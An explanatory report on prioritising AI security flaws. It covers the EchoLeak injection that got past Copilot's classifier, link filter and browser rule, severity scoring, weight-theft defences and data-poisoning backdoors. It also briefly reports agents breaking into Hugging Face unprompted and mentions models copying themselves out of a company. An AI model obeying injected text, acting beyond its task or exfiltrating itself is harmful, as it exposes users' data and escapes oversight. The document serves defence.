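AI makes it much cheaper to search for dangerous combinations of flaws. A system with 30 minor flaws has 4,060 possible sets of three. If an expert needs an hour to assess each set, checking them all takes about two working years. If a model can assess each set for a hypothetical $1, checking them all costs $4,060.

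Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives some evidence that models can now do this work. The company, which delivers and protects web traffic, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. The model could combine low-severity bugs, which would normally sit in a backlog, into one serious exploit, though Cloudflare does not say how often it succeeded. Other frontier models found many of the same bugs but stopped before joining them into a working attack. An agent may also use its attack skills without an attacker asking it to. According to the evaluator METR, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

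To find combinations, a team can record what each flaw requires and what it gives an attacker, then link flaws where one provides what another requires. Suppose an agent has three flaws that let strangers put text in front of it, one excessive permission to read private files, and two ways for data to leave. That makes 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 complete attacks. Fixing one entry flaw leaves four, fixing one exit leaves three, and removing the permission leaves none. The team should therefore remove the permission first, even if it has the lowest score on its own.

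Some combinations of flaws work only on paper. Cloudflare has a separate agent check whether an attacker's input can reach a bug from outside the system, and considers this the most important stage of its process. A combination that fails this check can move back down the queue.

### The EchoLeak case

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could steal a company's data by sending one email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow instructions hidden in it and send private information to the attacker, all without the employee clicking on anything. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Copilot can reach emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal documents.

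*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the attack got past several safeguards. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that limited which websites the page could contact. Researchers at Aim Security found a gap in each. The gap in the classifier alone would have let an attacker influence answers, and the gap in the browser rule would have been useless without data to send through it.

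Aim Security had a working demonstration of the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft privately. Microsoft deployed a full fix in May, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

The fix took about four months, although Microsoft runs Copilot itself and customers had nothing to install. OpenAI took less time to fix ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent. It received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A team that has to close gaps in several safeguards should allow months, even for hosted code.

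ShadowLeak also shows that customers can't fully rely on their own monitoring while they wait for a fix. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might not have appeared in the victim's browser or company network logs, and only OpenAI was well placed to watch for it.

### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft publishes the severity ratings that its security staff use as guidelines for AI flaws. Prompt injection is rated "critical" if it lets an attacker extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any user interaction. If the user has to click, the rating drops to "important". The same ratings apply when an attacker achieves these results by subtly altering an image or other input so that the model misreads it.

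Microsoft rates a flaw by the result of an attack and considers ease of exploitation separately. This is sensible for high-skill attacks because the rare skill they require does not make the possible harm look smaller. But Microsoft does not explain how much weight ease of exploitation gets or when staff should reconsider it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a flaw that only experts can exploit would wait longer for a fix.

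EchoLeak fits the critical category. An earlier version of the attack, which got past the classifier and the link filter but not the browser rule, would have rated only important because the victim still had to click a link. The same researchers found one more gap that raised the attack to critical. When a report describes an attack that needs a click, the team should ask whether another open flaw could make the click unnecessary. An agent that browses the web for its user might also click the link itself.

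Microsoft gives no severity rating to two kinds of report. It does not regard extracting a product's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as a vulnerability, and it classifies problems with generated content, such as hate speech, only as in or out of scope.

### How AIVSS scores an agent

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS, starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, as Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced. It uses two formulas:

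- Uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (sum of agent factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The base score must come from CVSS version 4.0. An assessor gives each of ten agent factors 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present. The other two inputs have fixed values:

| Input | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | attackers are using the flaw | 1.00 |
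| | working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists (default) | 0.97 |
| | no known exploit | 0.50 |
| Mitigation factor | no or weak mitigation (default) | 1.00 |
| | partial mitigation | 0.83 |
| | strong, validated mitigation | 0.67 |

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goals through repeated conversations, and the assistant starts giving inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, partly because the attack takes considerable skill. The agent factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding this to the CVSS score gives an AIVSS score of 7.1, or "high". If there were no known exploit, the AIVSS score would be 4.7, or "medium".

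The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so it raises the scores of minor flaws more than those of severe ones. This helps teams notice neglected agent flaws, but it also crowds the top of the scale. CVSS rates three of OWASP's ten worked examples critical, while AIVSS rates seven critical and the other three high. OWASP chose these examples to illustrate serious risks, so scores in an ordinary backlog should be less extreme. Still, AIVSS may do little to separate the most urgent flaws for a team with many powerful agents.

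OWASP advises teams to compare severity bands and ignore small score differences within them. It also warns against averaging scores, because a rise from 5 to 6 does not represent the same increase in harm as a rise from 9 to 10. The AIVSS formula is open to the same objection as CVSS, because both do arithmetic with ordered labels.

The mitigation factor needs the most care with high-skill attacks. It multiplies the whole score, and the factor for strong mitigation is 0.67, so a flaw behind strong mitigation can't score above 6.7 ("medium"), however much damage it could do. If the mitigation is strong only because few people know how to get past it, a new tool could suddenly raise the score by a third of its maximum. OWASP says the 0.67 is a provisional judgement that it will revise as organisations report results. Until then, a team should use that factor only for protections that don't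 depend on the attacker lacking skill.

### EchoLeak under the three systems

GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two CVSS 3.1 scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST's NVD. Both organisations rated attack complexity low and the loss of confidentiality high. Microsoft also counted a minor loss of integrity and treated the damage as spreading to components under a different security authority. The 1.8-point difference therefore comes from how each organisation described the harm, not from any disagreement about skill.

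AIVSS requires a CVSS version 4.0 score, and translating NVD's ratings into that version gives 8.7. Scoring the agent factors requires judgement, and the table shows one reasonable way to apply OWASP's rubric to Copilot as it worked in the attack.

| Factor | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | acting without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | breadth and privilege of tools | 0 |
| Language | how far natural language controls actions | 0.5 |
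| Context | how much surrounding data drives decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | different results from the same input | 0.5 |
| Opacity | difficulty of tracing decisions | 0.5 |
| Persistence | memory kept between sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | taking on other roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent | dependence on other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | changing its own tools, code or goals | 0 |
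| Sum | | 3.5 |

With the default values for the other inputs, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.35 × 0.97 = 0.44 and the score is 9.1, or "critical". The tools factor is zero because OWASP's rubric gives no points for read-only tools. This is odd, since permission to read private files made EchoLeak dangerous. Giving the factor full marks would raise the score only to 9.3, because the CVSS base is already high.

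Suppose only an expert can carry out the attack today, but next year anyone can with a script. The table compares the scores at these two stages and at an earlier one, when the flaw is only theoretical. The CVSS scores use the version 3.1 multiplier for exploit code, with the other temporal metrics kept at 1.

| System | No known exploit | Expert's demonstration | Script in common use |
|---|---|---|---|
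| CVSS 3.1, Microsoft's ratings | 8.5 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| CVSS 3.1, NVD's ratings | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Microsoft's classification | critical | critical | critical |
| AIVSS | 8.9 | 9.1 | 9.2 |

None of the scores changes much when an exploit goes from needing an expert to being scripted. The AIVSS score rises by 0.014 points before rounding. OWASP kept this difference small deliberately, arguing that attackers can often write agent exploits in ordinary language and that AI can quickly turn a description or demonstration into a working attack. AIVSS therefore treats an expert's demonstration almost like a common tool by default. This is a cautious assumption for judging how serious a flaw is, but a team can't use it to estimate how much time it has.

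A wrong assumption about mitigation would matter much more. Before Aim Security's report, Microsoft could have pointed to its three safeguards. EchoLeak would have scored 7.6 if an assessor had rated them as partial mitigation, and 6.1 if strong.

The threat information must also be current. GCVE's copy of Microsoft's entry lists exploit code as "unproven", although Aim Security had built a working demonstration five months before publication. The same page gives an EPSS probability of 7.2% for November 2026, higher than for 94% of flaws, even though Microsoft had fixed the hosted service 18 months earlier. A forecast based on a flaw's public record can stay high after the developer has removed the flaw everywhere.

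A team can use any of these systems to judge severity, then use the lead-time rule to decide when to start fixing the flaw. If a script is a year away and the fix takes four months, as Microsoft's did, work has to start within eight months. The date is nearly always uncertain, so work should usually start earlier.

### Repairs that remove a whole class of attacks

Training a filter to recognise a reported prompt injection is often the quickest repair, but attackers can reword the instructions. In EchoLeak, the link filter blocked the usual link format but missed an equivalent one.

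A filter gives less protection as attacks become easier to generate, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a filter stops 95% of the variations on a known attack. If the attempts are independent, an expert who writes three by hand has about a 14% chance of getting at least one through, while a script that tries 50 has about a 92% chance.

Removing a permission, by contrast, protects against attacks that nobody has reported yet. If an agent cannot read payroll files, no wording will make it reveal them, however many times an attacker tries. Isolation, such as running the agent's code on a machine with no route to internal systems, offers the same kind of protection. Both repairs can have flaws of their own.

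Developers can usually predict the drawbacks of these fixes, because they know which functions users will lose. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. Copilot may then miss relevant information. A legal team searching internal contracts would hardly notice, but a sales team that works mostly with customers' emails would lose much of the product's value. Letting each customer choose reduces this loss, although customers who leave the risky setting on remain exposed.

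Reddy and Gujral also suggest labelling text from outside the company and instructing the model never to follow commands in it. This helps, but it is weaker than a permission because it depends on the model obeying the right instructions, which the model failed to do in EchoLeak.

Human approval falls between the two. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and 20 of them spend money or send data outside the company. At 30 seconds each, a person can review those 20 in ten minutes. Reviewing all 1,000 would take more than eight hours, and the reviewer would probably start approving them without reading. Approval also has to cover every way data can leave. In EchoLeak, the data left when the program displayed Copilot's answer, so requiring approval for emails would not have stopped it.

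Cloudflare makes a similar case for limiting what attackers can reach. Some security teams now aim to install patches within two hours of publication, but if regression testing takes a day, they can meet that target only by skipping the tests. When Cloudflare let a model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else. The company recommends putting defences in front of vulnerable software and separating its parts, so that a delay in patching matters less. Cloudflare sells products that do this, but its argument about testing still holds.

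For a serious flaw, the team can install a filter now and start the broader repair on the schedule the lead-time rule suggests. The flaw should stay in the queue after the filter goes live. If removing any one of the three elements Willison describes would ruin the product, a filter and close monitoring may be the best protection available.

For flaws whose AIVSS score comes mostly from the uplift, OWASP recommends constraining the agent, for example by reducing its autonomy or memory, before patching the flaw. In the goal-manipulation example, lowering the factor sum from 6.5 to 3 would cut the score from 7.1 to 4.4. For EchoLeak, lowering it from 3.5 to 1.5 would cut the score only from 9.1 to 8.9. Restricting permissions so that the agent can't reach private data would reduce the risk by more than that small drop suggests, so after such a change the assessor should also recalculate the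 CVSS base score.

### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

How a vendor defines a vulnerability affects which flaws reach the triage team. Of the 264 AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that develop models, 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI flaws.

Vendors are most willing to accept reports that describe a familiar security failure. Of the policy positions on flaws defined by their result, such as unauthorised actions or access to another customer's data, 91% were to accept reports, a higher share than for prompt injection. For harmful or insecure output, ten positions were to accept reports and 12 were to reject them. For hallucination, one was to accept and six were to reject.

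Vendors may respond differently to a report that "the model follows hidden text" than to one showing that an outsider can read a customer's mail, even if the underlying flaw is the same. Requiring a demonstrated result keeps trivial reports out of the queue, but it can also lead vendors to reject one part of a serious attack because nobody has yet found the other parts.

Some of the reasons vendors gave for exclusions are particularly unsuitable for high-skill attacks. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, five cited a lack of reproducibility and four cited low risk. An attack that only an expert can carry out may meet all three grounds for exclusion when the vendor's staff first try it, but none of them once somebody writes a script.

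Rewards are less of an obstacle. Of the 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws of equal severity. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others, and four paid less.

A vendor can decline to pay for a minor report and still keep it on file. Microsoft's exclusion of system prompts is reasonable for a single report, since a system prompt on its own may reveal nothing sensitive. But an attacker can learn from it which tools an agent has and which requests it will refuse, which makes an attack easier. If the vendor records what each rejected report would give an attacker, its staff can check new reports against those records and reopen an old report when a new one supplies the rest of an attack.

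## Triaging threats to model weights and flaws inside them

A report of a "vulnerability in model weights" can refer to any of three problems. An attacker might steal the weights file, copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers, or plant a flaw that the model learns during training, such as a hidden backdoor. Each needs a different fix, so the team should identify the problem before estimating a lead time. The lead times in the table are planning assumptions.

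| | Theft of the weights | Copying through the interface | Flaw learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needed now | from ordinary criminal skill to a state's resources, depending on the defences | ordinary machine-learning skill and many queries | little to write poisoned documents, more to get them into the training data |
| Possible loss | the complete model, without safeguards, permanently | an imitation, often weaker than the original | hidden behaviour in every copy of the model |
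| Repair | harden buildings, hardware, networks and staff access | limit queries and ban accounts | screen the data and retrain |
| Lead time | months to years | days for limits, but no complete fix | weeks to months |

### RAND's attacker and security levels

The usual scale for weight theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that a system needs to withstand those attackers.

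| Attackers | Security level | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | SL1 | multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| OC2: professionals making a moderate effort | SL2 | weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | SL3 | interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of security |
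| OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | SL4 | hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | SL5 | a completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND lists 38 routes to model weights, and its experts rated how feasible each was for each level of attacker. Eight were probably out of reach for the three weakest levels (OC1 to OC3) but not for the states above them. Ordinary triage would put these high-skill attacks last. The ratings describe feasibility in 2024, and the experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers.

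Techniques can also become available to less capable attackers. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. A team that defers a flaw because only an OC4 group could exploit it should write down what an OC3 group still lacks.

RAND also warns against judging a state's attack by what it would cost to develop from scratch. An exploit for the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or build, but an agency that already has one can reuse it for far less. A high price is therefore a bigger obstacle to newcomers than to agencies that have already paid it.

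### What developers have promised and built

In 2024 RAND concluded that security level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading AI companies at about SL3, which is not meant to stop attacks by states.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models can automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, but it plans to maintain at least its current protections, which aim to stop most attackers, and to research stronger ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had previously committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. It now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

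Some of the research has produced working prototypes. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of exploring ambitious security projects, such as simulating its work on isolated networks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in May it postponed the first phase of the network project from 15 May to 30 September so it could put the resources into general hardening. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

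In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test how much the environments would reduce productivity. It had listed the controls it needed and begun putting them into production, but had not focused on matching physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

The general hardening is targeted for 1 July 2027. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so a model that governments badly want to steal might exist before the hardening is finished.

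### Why the strongest protection takes years

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose members include security staff from AI companies, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft focuses on measures companies cannot add at short notice, such as secure buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

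The draft requires AI chips, for example, to protect the model even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Current commercial chips don't meet this requirement, and new security features take years to develop, so a company that waits until it needs them will be too late to influence the design.

The task force wants companies to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. This suggests splitting the fix into slow work done in advance and a final switch-on. Suppose the slow work takes 24 months and the switch-on takes another six. With six months' warning of a serious threat, a company that has already done the slow work is ready in time, while one that has done nothing is exposed for two years after the threat arrives. The lead-time rule therefore applies to the slow work now, and the switch-on can wait for a warning.

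Some of these measures work even against very skilled attackers. The draft calls for a physical limit on how quickly data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Copying out two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but about six months at one megabit per second. Better hacking skills barely shorten that time, although a thief could still try to carry a disk out.

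The limit also gets in the way of legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites might become infeasible or require daily deliveries of encrypted disks. RAND's experts heatedly debated similar limits. Some thought the limits were very useful and hardly affected legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

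Preventing theft matters so much because a thief avoids nearly all of the cost of making the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The developer also cannot monitor the stolen copy, ban its users or update its safeguards. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing cases at Meta and the French company Mistral.

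### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in business software made by other companies and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages. Cathedral was working under a programme that rewards researchers for finding flaws.

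Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. It said the researchers had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The company also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

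Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the test's national security implications and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data, and in its draft report it calls the weakness "a wake-up call for every company in America". Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for *The Washington Post*. He considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside vendors better, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

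The 12-hour figure leaves out the days of failed attempts, and the published accounts don't include the test's cost. Authorised testers also don't have to worry about arrest. On the other hand, a real attacker would not have tried to limit the data they took and might have gone further. The case is good evidence that AI agents can make it easy to gain initial access to a company's systems, but weak evidence of how hard it would be to reach the weights.

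The first step could still make later ones easier, because internal messages may show who has access to the weights and which tools they use. Anthropic closed this route quickly by switching off the affected software until the vendors confirmed fixes. A team should record an exposed business tool and a badly isolated weight store as separate flaws with separate lead times, but link them as possible steps in one attack.

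### The case for spending less on the strongest attackers

Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 would be enough to stop every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If either view is right, SL5 is a poor investment, because it is either unnecessary or ineffective.

Isolating the weights would also slow research. Some of the experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Suppose isolation costs a company $500 million a year in lost research and lowers the annual chance of theft from 10% to 5%. Isolation is then worth the money only if a theft would cause more than $10 billion in losses. Few companies would reach that figure by counting only their own losses, but a stolen model could do a lot of harm to other people.

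A thief's advantage may also be short-lived. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyber skills. If so, stealing today's model would give an attacker those skills only a few months early. This is a reasonable argument against an expensive effort to protect one model, but a weaker one against secure buildings and chips, which would also protect later models that could be much more valuable.

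Attackers may have easier routes than breaking through the strongest technical defences. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Yildirim reports that a former OpenAI engineer is accused of secretly planting a recording device in a restricted conference room. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The group could then use the model, which is much less than having its weights.

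Thieves may not need the weights if they can learn how to build a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some of this knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Limiting outgoing data does not prevent such leaks.

These are strong reasons to get the basics right first, as Anthropic did when it moved resources to general hardening. RAND also advises companies to put one level's measures properly in place before investing in the next. But it says a company that must move up several levels within a few years may need to start the slowest measures early.

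The best candidates for early spending are defences that are slow to build and also work against insiders. A hardware limit on outgoing data qualifies, because it restricts an employee as much as a foreign agency. Thiergart and colleagues add that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the company.

### Copying a model through its interface

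A rival can imitate a model without breaking into any system. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In model extraction, an attacker tries to reconstruct a model's parameters from its outputs. RAND includes both among its 38 routes, though its experts agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain.

Distillation depends more on volume than on rare skill. Suppose a rival wants a billion tokens of answers, which would cost $20,000 at $20 per million. If the developer allows each account a million tokens a day, collecting them takes almost three years with one account but only ten days with 100. RAND includes a limit on queries per login at SL3, but it works against distillation only if the developer can tell when many accounts belong to the same customer.

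A developer can introduce limits on large-scale distillation within days but cannot prevent it completely while still selling answers, so it is better handled as continuing abuse, with monitoring and bans, than as a flaw to patch. Extraction is closer to a high-skill attack, since a published method could make it much easier. If a method depends on an output detail such as exact token probabilities, the developer may be able to remove that detail quickly.

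### Backdoors that need few documents

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with documents that teach the model the hidden behaviour. Earlier work assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, a share of 0.1%, for example, would be about 155,000 documents of typical length.

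In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers, from Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

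The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The attack on the largest model needed about 600 times fewer documents than the old assumption implied. The estimate of its difficulty had been wrong from the start, and no new tool or attacker ability had made it easier. Forecasts based on attacks becoming easier over time would have missed this. If a team defers a flaw because an attack seems to need huge resources, it should find out whether anyone has tested that belief, and test it if the experiment is affordable.

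The result does not mean that anybody can plant a dangerous backdoor in a leading model. Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. The study also assumed that the attacker could get the documents into the training data. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. But an attacker would have to poison the data for a later training stage, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor that supplies it.

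Backdoors are hard to repair because ordinary tests can miss behaviour that appears only after the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened one type of backdoor, but slowly and at varying rates. Thiergart and colleagues regard reliable screening for poisoned data as an unsolved research problem. Their draft requires companies to keep outside data separate until it passes automated and human checks.

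Anthropic has built a prototype that verifies whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could detect whether someone swapped or altered the model after training, but it would not reveal a backdoor already in the original weights.

A backdoor may take skill to plant, but anyone who learns its trigger can use it, so a leak could quickly let many people exploit it. As a stopgap before retraining, the developer can filter the trigger out of prompts to a hosted model within days, but only if it knows the trigger.

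### Weighing flaws before an open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can release a corrected version, but attackers can keep using the old one. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, notes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so take-down requests may reach some copies. These requests are less useful against a smaller model on someone's own computer.

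For an open release, the important period is therefore how long the model will stay useful to attackers, not how long a fix takes. The rare attack in the lead-time example causes a $100 million loss and succeeds 0.01 times a year at first, with the rate doubling every six months. The table shows the expected loss:

| Period of exposure | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Hosted model, fixed in two weeks | $0.04 million |
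| Open model, useful to attackers for one year | $2.2 million |
| Open model, useful to attackers for three years | $45 million |

If the rate never rose, the three-year figure would be only $3 million. Before publishing the weights, a developer should therefore consider attacks that almost nobody can carry out yet, especially if newer models are unlikely to make this one obsolete soon.

A developer can also reduce what an attacker would gain, for example by removing cyberattack material from the training data. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try to train the model on that material.

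## Setting deadlines and rescoring deferred flaws

Deferring a flaw that is hard to exploit is safe only if the team reviews it again before the attack becomes easy. A severity score doesn't set a date for that review, so some organisations use decision tables, which turn a few facts about a flaw into a priority or a deadline.

### A decision tree in place of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a set of decision trees from the coordination centre CERT/CC. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers determine the action to take. Each question usually has two to five answers, so the policy fits in a small table. CERT/CC's *SSVC* argues that without such a table, technical staff end up making policy, using scores such as 7.6 and 5.9 that the managers responsible for the risk often don't understand. Software can apply the table to thousands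 of flaws, but people remain responsible for its contents.

CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* describes the version for companies that write patches. It has four questions:

- **Exploitation:** is there no known exploit, public exploit code or an active attack?
- **Utility:** is the attack laborious, efficient or "super effective"? This depends on whether attackers can automate it and how valuable each target is.
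- **Technical impact:** does the attacker gain partial or total control?
- **Public safety impact:** is it minimal or significant?

Each of the 36 combinations leads to one of four priorities. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, "scheduled" means using ordinary maintenance time, "out-of-cycle" means taking people off other projects, and "immediate" means using everyone available.

SSVC assigns "defer" only when every question gets the mildest answer. A flaw that gives total control and threatens public safety is rated "out-of-cycle" even if the attack is laborious and nobody is known to have used it. Serious flaws that take high skill to exploit are therefore not deferred. But a flaw with no known exploit can never be rated "immediate", and the table doesn't account for how long the repair will take.

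### CISA's four questions and deadlines

In 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the list of exploited flaws that several studies in earlier sections used. Federal agencies had to fix listed flaws by set deadlines and report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that the rules did not penalise agencies for missing a deadline.

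On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced those rules with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. One reason it gives in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between a patch's release and its exploitation. The deadline for each flaw now depends on four questions:

- Is the flaw in KEV?
- Can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps of exploitation?
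- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

The deadlines below are in calendar days and come from the directive's Table 1, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* reproduces.

| System and attack | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, not automatable | next upgrade | next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
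| Internal, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days + forensic check |
| Exposed, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + forensic check |
| Exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days + forensic check |

The forensic check looks for signs that an attacker has already broken in. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the system, whenever that is.

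Agencies must start following these deadlines by 7 December 2026, according to Securin, a security company. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt its matching rules by the same date. That could affect AI companies that sell hosted models to the government.

### Where a grave flaw with no known exploitation lands

The next table shows what changes as the attack gets easier for a flaw that gives an attacker total control. The last column applies SSVC's table for patch writers, assuming a significant impact on public safety.

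| Stage | Deadline if exposed | Deadline if internal | Priority for writing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only, no known use | 14 days | next upgrade | out-of-cycle |
| Attack can be automated | 3 days | 60 days | out-of-cycle |
| Automated, with public exploit code | 3 days | 60 days | immediate |
| In KEV | 3 days + forensic check | 3 days + forensic check | immediate |

Under CISA's table, a severe flaw on an exposed system is fairly urgent from the start. The same flaw on an internal system has no fixed deadline, which is a poor fit for model weights. If only a state could exploit a flaw in the internal system that stores the weights, and nobody is known to have done so, the fix can wait until the next upgrade. A flaw that lets attackers use scripts to gain partial control of a public website must be fixed within 14 days, although the possible loss is far smaller.

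CISA wrote these deadlines for agencies that install updates, but most of the work of protecting weights comes before an update exists. CISA (2026) recommends the approach to other organisations too, but an AI developer that adopts the table should set its own deadlines for assets it cannot recover. It also needs a substitute for KEV, such as signs of exploitation in its logs, because KEV leaves out flaws without a CVE identifier.

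### Whether "automatable" captures falling skill

An attack counts as automatable if attackers can reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. CERT/CC's *Gathering Information about Automatable* tells analysts to answer "yes" if they can sketch a plausible way to do all four that accounts for common defences, even without working code. If analysts know nothing about the attack, "yes" is the safer assumption.

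The answer can be "no" because a person has to direct how the exploit is prepared for each target. An AI model may be able to do this instead, in which case the answer should change to "yes". The question therefore covers one important way that attacks become easier.

Asking only whether an attack can be fully automated misses cases where it still needs a person but takes much less skill. Suppose an attack used to take a specialist six months, and a student with an AI model can now do it in an afternoon, but somebody still has to adapt it to each victim. The answer is still "no". This is a serious gap if Tenable is right that most real-world exploitation is targeted rather than mass-automated, though Tenable has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells software that ranks flaws by other evidence as well.

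The answer can also be "yes" while skill is still scarce, because an expert who has written a reliable script has automated the attack even if nobody else has the script. The answer is therefore a cautious guide to priority, but it doesn't reliably show who can carry out the attack today.

Public exploit code affects CISA's deadlines less directly than it affects SSVC's priorities. Securin points out that the directive reduces SSVC's three states of exploitation to whether a flaw is in KEV, so public code matters only as evidence that an attack is automatable. CISA publishes whether an attack is automatable for every CVE, but if a flaw has no CVE identifier, the developer has to notice the code and update that answer.

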